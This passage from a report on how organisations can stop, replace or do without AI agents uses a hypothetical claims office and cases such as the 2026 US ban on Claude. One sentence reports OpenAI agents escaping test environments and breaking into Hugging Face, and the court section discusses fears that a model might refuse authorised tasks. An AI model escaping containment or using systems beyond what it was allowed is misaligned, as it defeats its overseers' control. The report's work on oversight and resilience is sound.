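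Shen and Tamkin's quiz provides some indirect measurement, because they chose its questions with the supervision of AI-written code in mind. It tested whether people could read code, which they need to do to verify it before use, whether they understood the concepts well enough to judge its design, and whether they could debug it when it failed. They left out writing code line by line, which they considered less important. The gap between the two groups was largest on debugging and smallest on reading. A team in this position might understand what its coordinator is meant to do but be unable to find out why it has paid a claimant twice.

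The breakdown by question type was exploratory, and the participants worked alone on small tasks for about an hour, whereas a real team has colleagues, documents and months to learn. However, Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of knowledge with agents that write code on their own, because users no longer have to think about what to ask, though they did not test this.

One individual account also suggests this. The junior developer in the Korean diary study had long copied code back and forth without fully understanding what surrounded it, and he described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". This is an anecdote, and it doesn't show how many teams are in a similar state.

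A team can also ask a model to explain or repair code that a model wrote. This often works, and for small faults it may be quicker than asking someone who knows the program, but it is a poor plan for when that model is the component that has failed. In the Trio experiment, the people who relied on the assistant to fix errors were also the slowest and scored the lowest, though there were only four of them and they may have had the most trouble to begin with.

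To switch off a language model, staff in the claims office need to know what it receives, what it passes on, which records only it holds, and what the other agents do when it doesn't respond. They can know all this even though none of them can say exactly how the model arrives at a particular sentence. They may also lack this knowledge about a 50-line program that anyone could read, if nobody has read it.

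### Which skills an office can afford to lose

Dropping skills that a machine has made unnecessary is an ordinary part of specialisation. Accountants stopped adding up columns by hand when software took over. Shen and Tamkin note that this freed them for work such as tax strategy. Goedecke argues that employers pay software engineers to deliver working products, so an engineer who avoids AI in order to learn more may be worse at the job. A graduate student in the Korean study decided during her four days without models that learning to code wasn't worth her time, because she was a researcher, not a developer.

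This argument is good when someone else keeps the skill and can supply it in time. An office doesn't need staff who can repair the lift, because it can call an engineer and use the stairs meanwhile. The argument is much weaker when every insurer has given the same task to the same few models. The temporary staff who might once have written claims letters may then be as out of practice as the supervisors, and every other office will want them on the same day.

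Specialisation also depends on people being able to tell when the work they have handed over is wrong. An accountant who has stopped adding up by hand can still see that a tax bill of £4 million for a corner shop is absurd. The supervisors need the same ability, both while the component is working and after it has gone. They may already have lost some of it if they have come to rely on the checking agent.

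For the drafting agent to be removable, the people in the office have to be able to do four things without it:

- Recognise a wrong decision or amount from the claim and the policy.
- Find out which claims are open, what the office has promised and which payments it has made.
- Stop the agent and restart it without losing claims or repeating payments.
- Settle by hand the claims that can't wait.

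An engineer could handle the restart and a supervisor the decisions, provided both are available when the agent fails. Nobody needs to match the agent's speed, but if lack of practice has halved the supervisors' unaided pace, the office can count on only 15 claims a day instead of 30. It would then have to keep its list of urgent cases below 15 or find more people. Skills such as typing quickly, remembering clause numbers or writing an elegant closing paragraph can lapse without much harm.

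The hardest question is whether people can keep judging work they no longer do. Bainbridge would say they can't for long, since such knowledge develops through use and feedback. The Trio experiment gives slight evidence against this. The two people who had the assistant write code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%, the best of any group. But their task was small enough to understand within half an hour, and two people are far too few to rely on.

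Experienced supervisors may keep their judgement for years, as the Norwegian doctors kept theirs after a period with AI. A supervisor who joined after the agents were introduced may never have decided a claim unaided, and so has no earlier skill to regain. They would need to decide real claims themselves during training, and probably from time to time afterwards. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice on the job.

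## Cases in which a model was withdrawn from organisations that relied on it

An organisation usually gets a component back after an outage, but after a withdrawal it may never get the component back, and it may have had no say in the decision. The best-documented case is the US government's order in 2026 to stop using Claude. In smaller cases, suppliers cut off a customer or announced that they would, disabled a new model because of a government order, or paused their own work with a model.

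### The order to stop using Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems when the ban began.

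In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for contract terms permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage national security systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

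In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

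In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. (The court dates her memo 5 March and CBS News dates it 6 March.) She would consider exemptions only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists". According to *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (Financial Express, 2026), she gave priority to highly sensitive systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and contractors had the same 180 days to certify that they had complied.

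### Agencies that stopped in days, and one that took months

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of the announcement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists what they did. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on an AI service it provides to other agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the ban, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

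These agencies could evidently block a model quickly. It is much less clear whether their other work carried on as well as before, because the court was deciding whether the ban was lawful and had no reason to count late or faulty work.

At the Pentagon, which relied on Claude more heavily, removal was slow and unpopular. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported three weeks into the ban that some staff were searching large sets of data by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job they had given to Claude. Developers had lost Claude Code. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many instructions and workflows that its builders had created with Claude Code. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

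Joe Saunders, who runs a government contracting firm, told the same outlet that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the Pentagon had allowed. Some users delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute ended. Most of these people spoke anonymously and liked the tool they were losing, and they spoke in the first weeks, when the disruption was probably at its worst.

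The Pentagon finished much sooner than Saunders had estimated. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete. The Maven work had moved "months ago", with ChatGPT and Grok among the replacements. In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

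The removal therefore took about seven months. It is unclear whether the Pentagon shortened the certification process or Saunders had overestimated how long it would take. The department still missed its 180-day target, which ran from 5 March to 1 September. Technical difficulty may not explain the whole delay, because a court had suspended much of the ban in late March.

The evidence on how well the replacements work is thin. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But he had negotiated against Anthropic and written the memo that justified the ban, so he was not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model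 to their email, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter either. A more useful test would be to give Claude and its replacements the same intelligence files and compare their errors, but neither official mentioned one.

Nor has the government put a public price on the change. Contractors bore some of the cost. Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. A government contracts lawyer quoted by Financial Express doubted that most suppliers could certify that nothing from Anthropic remained anywhere in their supply chains. Software may contain open-source code that came from the company, for example. Anthropic itself feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood.

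### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts, under different laws, and got different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended it on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising them and had not given it a chance to respond first. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she permanently blocked the designation challenged in her court. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so her rulings did not require it to keep Claude.

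The D.C. Circuit considered a parallel designation under a separate supply-chain law. It refused to suspend that designation on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The vote was 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

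On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The Washington ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

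In the memo justifying the ban, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it running, and could not see the Pentagon's requests. Each new version was a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. The Pentagon was therefore better protected against the supplier changing or shutting down its model than a claims office that rents a hosted one.

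A customer that runs a model on its own systems is still exposed to faults present on delivery, which advance testing would have to catch. That was closer to Katsas's concern. Thayer (2026) made a broader case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Thayer argued that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable worry for a customer with only one supplier, but it is weaker as an explanation of the ban, because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

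### Suppliers that withdrew a model

Suppliers gave very different amounts of notice in the other cases:

| Case | Notice | What users could turn to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf loses direct access to Claude, June 2025 | Less than five days | Claude through other hosts or users' own accounts, and other models | Anthropic cut most of the direct access |
| Anthropic disables Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Anthropic's other models | Service returned after 19 days |
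| OpenAI plans to leave Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days | Other models, or users' own OpenAI accounts | OpenAI cancelled the plan |

Windsurf is a coding tool that offers its customers models from outside suppliers. Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models after news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly about the short notice.

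The government directive of 12 June came in the same month as Fable 5's launch, so few customers could have built much around the model. Customers could also fall back on Anthropic's older models. The same order would probably have done far more damage if it had covered a model that offices had used for a year. It is unclear how much work customers lost in those 19 days.

OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reports that the proposed cutoff date, 12 November, gave users the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

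Much of Cursor would have kept working without OpenAI's models. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that they handled about 5% of user traffic, and Cursor already offered Claude and models of its own. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. But the 5% figure is an average, so it could mean that everyone used OpenAI for one request in 20, or that one user in 20 used nothing else. Users who relied only on OpenAI would have faced much more disruption in November.

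Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paid OpenAI directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would have restored chat and the ordinary agent, but not autocomplete, cloud agents or automated jobs, which also depended on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI never cut off access. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX uses the models and gives Grok Build access to the newer GPT-6 family. OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed that the company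 did not want to lose a popular coding tool while trying to raise its revenue before a stock market listing. If so, OpenAI also depended on its customer, which made it harder to withdraw the models.

Neither the developers who ignored the deadline nor the Pentagon staff who waited for Claude to come back could have known what would happen, though the developers turned out to be right and the staff wrong. An office that receives a withdrawal notice can immediately test a substitute, which is useful whether or not the withdrawal goes ahead, and postpone the expensive parts of the move until closer to the date.

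Developers also take their own components out of service. In September 2026, OpenAI paused tool-using work by its most capable models. According to Engadget, it had already slowed development of its Astra model that summer, after its agents escaped from test environments and broke into Hugging Face. Astra had not been released, so that slowdown delayed OpenAI's own work, but no customer lost a working model.

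### Withdrawals that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often a withdrawal causes trouble, because smooth ones rarely make the news. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 withdrawals cause serious disruption. If journalists report 80% of the disruptive ones and 1% of the rest, readers will see 40 disruptive withdrawals and about ten smooth ones. They might conclude that four in five go badly, when the true share is one in 20.

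The reported cases also had unusual causes. The Claude case arose from a political dispute, the Fable 5 case from a government directive, and the Windsurf and Cursor cases from corporate rivalries. No customer in these four cases discovered that a model was giving dangerous answers and decided to remove it. OpenAI's pause comes closest to a safety withdrawal, but OpenAI was the developer and could repair the model itself. The cases are therefore better evidence of how removing a model disrupts an organisation than of how an organisation behaves when it suspects a fault.

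Unnoticed losses of quality may create the opposite bias, because an office that suffers one may count the model's withdrawal as a success.

### Can an organisation afford to use its switch?

An off switch is useful only if the organisation can bear the consequences of using it. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues more generally that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter commentary, makes a similar argument about programmers. If their instructions, tests and agents work only with one supplier's model on one platform, other companies control the most vulnerable parts of their work.

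A simple calculation shows how dependence affects the decision. Let p be the chance that a component has a serious fault, H the harm it will do if it has the fault and keeps running, and C the cost of doing without it. Stopping it is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ H

Suppose the supervisors in the claims office suspect a fault in the drafting agent that would cost £50,000 over the next day. Stopping the agent would delay 370 of the day's claims. If each delayed claim costs £20 in overtime and complaints, stopping costs £7,400, and they should stop if they think the fault is more than about 15% likely. If each costs £100, because the office has promised its customers a decision the same day, they should stop only if they think the fault is more than 74% likely. The switch works equally well in either case, but the office needs much stronger evidence to justify using it when it depends more on the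 agent.

In practice, the pressure to keep going may be even stronger, because the supervisors can be certain of the backlog but only suspect the fault.

Pentagon officials described Claude as an unacceptable risk but kept it for months, and Military Times reported that the military was still using it during the conflict with Iran. The exemption rule would have let Claude stay longest in critical work that had no alternative, where a fault could also do the most harm.

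How much this proves depends on whether the officials believed their own warnings. If they did, they left a component they considered dangerous in military systems because they could not do without it, as the argument predicts. Judge Lin found that their conduct was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. If she was right, the six months show that an immediate stop would have been very disruptive, but not that anyone knowingly tolerated a danger.

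The case also counts against a strong version of the argument, because the Pentagon did eventually remove Claude. One official told Military Times that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A determined leader can therefore override dependence, but seven months would be far too long if the component were actually unsafe. The people who ordered the removal were also not the ones doing searches in Excel, whereas a supervisor who has to choose between a suspect agent and a backlog of 370 claims faces the consequences directly.

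### Does a substitute solve the problem?

One objection is that dependence on a task is harmless if several components can do it. In the claims office, a tested substitute that cost £1,000 to bring in would reduce the threshold for acting from 15% to 2%, so the supervisors could act on a fairly weak suspicion. Cursor was in a similar position because it already had several other models in place. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its competitors.

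The objection holds when a substitute is ready. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, but the Pentagon still needed about seven months to switch. Even with a competitor willing to sell, it had to certify the competitor's model for classified systems and move workflows that its contractors had built around Claude.

Using several models doesn't guarantee a backup for each one. Michael said ChatGPT and Grok had different strengths depending on the mission. If staff use ChatGPT for one kind of analysis and Grok for another, and nobody practises swapping them, the Pentagon will have two single points of failure instead of one.

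The substitute may also have the same fault, especially if it comes from the same model family. Whether this matters depends on the reason for the withdrawal. An older Claude model was a good replacement for Fable 5 when the problem was a legal order that named Fable 5, but it would have been a poor one if the problem had been a training mistake that both models inherited. OpenAI's September pause applied to its most capable models as a group, so organisations could not move the same work to another of them.

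The Pentagon's change of supplier addressed only one of its stated concerns, its officials' distrust of Anthropic. The officials had also warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. That risk remained after the change because ChatGPT and Grok are also black boxes.

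Suppose the claims office's £1,000 substitute comes from the same family as the drafting agent and would share its fault nine times out of ten. Switching to it would prevent, on average, only £5,000 of the £50,000 harm. The supervisors would need to be more than 20% sure of the fault for the switch to be worth £1,000, compared with 15% for stopping the agent and letting the claims wait.

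## What rules require and what exercises can show

An office can act on a suspected fault only if somebody has prepared for the switch-off. Several laws and standards now cover this preparation. Some require only that an organisation be able to stop or replace a system, while others also require it to test this ability.

### Stopping a system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version updated to July 2026, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The article doesn't define a safe state, but for the claims office's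 coordinator it would presumably mean that every payment sent had been recorded.

The article also doesn't cover who does the work after the halt. A system could comply fully even if its users relied on it too heavily to stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* addresses this problem more directly. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is only one option, and neither article requires a drill.

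The amending regulation on EUR-Lex applies these duties only from 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs a system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never have to comply.

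The claims office would probably fall outside both articles. The insurance uses that the Act names as high-risk are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, according to the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. EIOPA says most other insurance AI remains under existing financial law.

### Keeping going, and leaving a supplier

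If the claims office belongs to an insurer in the EU, the most relevant law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA contains two duties that are easy to confuse.

Firms must keep important work going during a disruption and test their continuity plans at least once a year. Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024) adds that the tests must assess whether critical or important functions can continue. The text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces extends the tests to switching between the main infrastructure and its backup. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* gives a similar yearly rule for the smaller firms subject to DORA's lighter requirements.

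The exit duty concerns leaving a supplier permanently. DORA's text in Springlex (2022) requires firms to be able to end a contract without disrupting their business or lowering the quality of their service. They must identify alternatives and have a documented exit plan that is "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". The plan must allow for the supplier's service declining in quality as well as collapsing, so it should cover a model that keeps running but gets worse.

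FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* warns firms not to treat a continuity test as proof that they can leave a supplier, or the reverse. Moving the drafting agent to a backup for an afternoon tests continuity. Leaving its supplier may also mean moving data, redesigning controls, repeating security approvals and running two systems side by side. When the US government withdrew Claude, some agencies blocked it within days, but the Pentagon took months to replace it.

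A yearly test can also go out of date quickly. If the office has to change models about once a year, as one commercial system did, it may never test the same model twice. DORA requires another test after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions, and an office would be wise to treat a new model as such a change.

In its opinion, EIOPA sets out what national supervisors should expect from insurers under existing requirements, without adding new ones. Insurers should consider how much each AI system affects critical activities, keep fall-back plans, and look at each system's connections to other AI systems when they test it. They remain responsible for systems they buy from others.

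EIOPA suggests that stronger human oversight can compensate when nobody can fully explain a model's output. That works only if the people overseeing the model can still judge its output and have enough time to do so.

The main general framework in the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2023. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended, and for clear responsibility for using those mechanisms. It also calls for contingency processes in case high-risk data or AI systems from outside suppliers fail.

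| Rule | What it calls for | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A way to stop a high-risk system safely | No drill in the article |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to faults, with a backup as one option | No drill in the article |
| DORA, continuity | Plans to keep critical functions going | At least once a year |
| DORA, exit | A plan for leaving a supplier | "Sufficiently tested", with no fixed interval |
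| NIST framework (voluntary) | A way to deactivate a system, and plans for suppliers' failures | No fixed interval |

Most of these rules apply to one firm or system at a time, so they can miss a problem that many firms share. For example, a hundred insurers could each have a good exit plan that names the same substitute. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, warned in October 2025 that financial firms' use of generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models. It also found that authorities lacked the data to monitor this dependence well.

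The Bank of England raised similar concerns in April 2025. A survey it published with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in 2024 found that three companies accounted for 44% of the times firms named a model supplier. That figure doesn't show how much work depends on each supplier or how easily firms could switch.

DORA lets EU authorities directly oversee suppliers that the whole financial sector depends on. The authorities' first list of such suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

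### Mapping what depends on what

To plan for losing a component, an office first has to know what each one supports. Reid and colleagues recommend starting by breaking a job into tasks, tracing how each agent depends on the others, and working out the minimum that each agent must be able to do. They then look for tasks that only one agent can perform. They also suggest asking what abilities the office would need if it hired people for the same roles, which helps to identify human substitutes.

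Reid and colleagues look for agents that may fail together by checking whether the agents share a base model or training data, or have similar instructions. Their method covers only the analysis of risks, so the office still has to decide which ones it will accept.

The outages described earlier show that the map also needs to include hosts. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* quotes Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who adds the accounts, access keys and login systems that agents use. One expired key could stop all five agents in the claims office. A map of the office might look like this:

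| Task | Model | Host | Records needed | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A | Cloud 1 | Forms, emails and photographs | Supervisors, slowly |
| Retrieval | A | Cloud 1 | Policy database | Supervisors, slowly |
| Drafting | A | Cloud 1 | Clauses from retrieval | Supervisors, for urgent claims |
| Checking | B | Cloud 1 | Clauses from retrieval | Supervisors, untested |
| Coordinating | A | Cloud 1 | List of open claims and payments | None |

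The coordinator has no substitute, and reading down the table's columns shows what the tasks share. The office bought model B from a second supplier so that the checker would be independent, but a fault at Cloud 1 would stop both models. The drafting and checking agents also rely on the same clauses, so both may accept an out-of-date policy. The last column lists the same two supervisors for four jobs, which they can't all do at once.

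Some entries, such as the networks behind a supplier, will be guesses. The office should mark these as unknown, date the rest, and list a substitute as untested until someone has tried it.

### A day without the checking agent

The checker is a good choice for a first exercise because its loss is hard to see, and because the office has never found out whether the supervisors can replace it. Reid and colleagues advise testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The office could therefore rehearse on old claims, then switch the checker off for an hour, and only then try a full day:

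1. The exercise leader copies 40 settled claims, changes the names and puts one error in each letter. Some errors are obvious, such as the wrong name, and others are subtle, such as a limit from last year's policy. A colleague takes 40 of the day's real claims, so the supervisors still have 400 files.
2. At nine o'clock an engineer cuts the checker off from the rest of the system. It keeps running in the background, but only the leader sees its findings. The supervisors' screens look as they would in a real failure.
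3. The leader adds 20 of the faulty letters during the morning. If the supervisors haven't noticed the loss by one o'clock, the leader tells them, and then adds the other 20.
4. Approved letters and payments wait in a holding queue until the leader has compared them with the checker's findings. Urgent payments go first.
5. At the end of the day, the engineer reconnects the checker and tests it on letters with known errors.

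The supervisors should know that an exercise will take place that quarter, but not on which day. They should also know that nobody will use the results to judge them individually.

Comparing the morning with the afternoon helps to distinguish reliance from lost skill. Supervisors who catch 5 of the 20 errors in the morning and 16 in the afternoon have been leaving the work to the checker but can still do it. If they catch 5 and then 6, they may have lost the skill, or they may not have enough time to use it. An alarm would help the supervisors who improve in the afternoon but not those who don't.

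The office needs to set its pass and stop conditions beforehand, or it may be tempted to call any result acceptable:

| Measure | Pass | Stop or step in |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | At least 12 of 20 in the morning and 15 of 20 in the afternoon | Any planted or uncleared letter or payment leaves the holding queue |
| Time to notice | Two hours | Four hours, when the leader tells the supervisors |
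| Backlog at the end of the day | 50 claims or fewer | 100 claims, or an urgent claim that has waited two hours |
| Time to restore | 30 minutes, including the test letters | Two hours, when the office moves to a substitute |

The morning target of 12 allows for chance. Supervisors who catch 75% of errors in the long run would reach it about 96% of the time, those who catch half would reach it 25% of the time, and those who catch a fifth would almost never reach it. A target of 15 would fail the first group more than a third of the time. The afternoon target is higher because in the afternoon the supervisors know that nobody else is checking.

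The backlog limit is based on the supervisors' spare capacity. Approving 400 files normally takes them the whole day, so they can clear a backlog only by working overtime. A backlog of 50 files would take each of them an extra hour. If they read more carefully in the afternoon and spend four minutes on each file, they will finish only 120 of the 200 and fail the backlog test, even if they catch every error.

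Measuring only the time to notice a problem can miss a second delay, because finding the cause is harder than knowing that something is wrong. Reid and colleagues propose measuring how long a manager takes to trace a problem back to the original error, and the leader could record this time separately.

A reply from the checker doesn't show that it has been fully restored. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that organisations should examine AI output after a recovery, since the same input doesn't always produce the same result. The time limit for restoring the checker should reflect how long claimants can wait. FinTech Global notes that DORA's reporting template links recovery times to a business function rather than a supplier's contract.

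One successful day would not prove that the office is safe. Supervisors who expect an exercise some time that quarter may read more carefully than usual. Reid and colleagues warn that closer supervision during a trial can hide problems that appear later, and they suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in a simulation by a safety factor. If the supervisors miss 20% of errors in the rehearsal, a factor of two would mean planning for them to miss 40%. The choice of factor is a matter of judgement.

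The same exercise would not suit every component. Removing the drafting agent for a day would swamp the supervisors, so the office should test its removal on a small batch.

### Do such exercises work?

The best-known example from software is Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix built around 2010 that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In September 2014 Amazon had to restart many of the machines that Netflix rented. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of those failed to come back. It also reported that its software replaced the failed servers with little human help and that viewers lost no service.

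This is Netflix's own account of one event, and the company might have coped without the practice. It is still good evidence that a system can survive a fault much like those its engineers had rehearsed. The lesson applies fairly well to restarting the coordinator or switching to another host. It applies poorly to the checker, because a stopped server is easy to detect and another copy can replace it, whereas a supervisor has to recognise that a plausible letter is wrong.

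Aviation offers better evidence about people. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that staff in the claims office need to practise making decisions about claims more than typing letters.

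An earlier study by Casner and colleagues supports keeping the date of an exercise secret. Eighteen airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but much less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. If an office always removes the checker on the first Monday of the month, the exercise may mostly test how well staff handle a removal they expect.

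Both samples were small, and pilots are a favourable case because they have regular simulator sessions and standard procedures. Neither study randomly assigned pilots to more or less practice, so the studies can't show how much practice the claims supervisors would need.

Hospitals resemble the claims office more closely, because staff have to go back to paper when the computers fail. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) studied 76 patient-safety reports linked to failures of electronic health records. In nearly half, staff had not followed the backup procedure or the hospital had none. This shows that a written plan may not be enough. It doesn't mean that half of all backup procedures fail, because safety reports overrepresent the days when something went wrong. The study also didn't compare hospitals that held drills with those that didn't, so it can't show whether drills would have helped.

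### What practice costs

A full-day exercise might take about three days of staff time for preparation, supervision and overtime, which costs £1,200 at £400 a day. If the supervisors catch only a fifth of the 20 faulty letters the checker usually catches each day, and each letter that gets through costs £50 to put right, a silent failure of the checker would cost £800 a day, or £12,000 over three working weeks. If the exercise leads the office to install an alarm that cuts the failure to one day, it saves £11,200. Leaving aside the price of the alarm, the exercise is worth its cost if the chance of such a failure before the next exercise is more than about 11%.

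The office doesn't need an exercise to think of an alarm. Anyone who studies the map can see that the coordinator should hold letters when no check arrives, and the office should make such changes first. But alarms can fail too, as Wu's automatic checks did. A sensible compromise would be to test the alarm every week, which takes minutes, and hold the full exercise once or twice a year.

Keeping up the supervisors' own skills takes more time. A supervisor working unaided needs about 32 minutes to decide a claim and write the letter. If each of the two supervisors did three a week, they would together spend a little over three hours on practice, enough time to approve 80 of the agents' letters. Nobody has measured whether three a week is enough to maintain their skills. If approvals already fill the supervisors' day, an office would have to hire more staff or accept fewer claims before the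 practice could begin.
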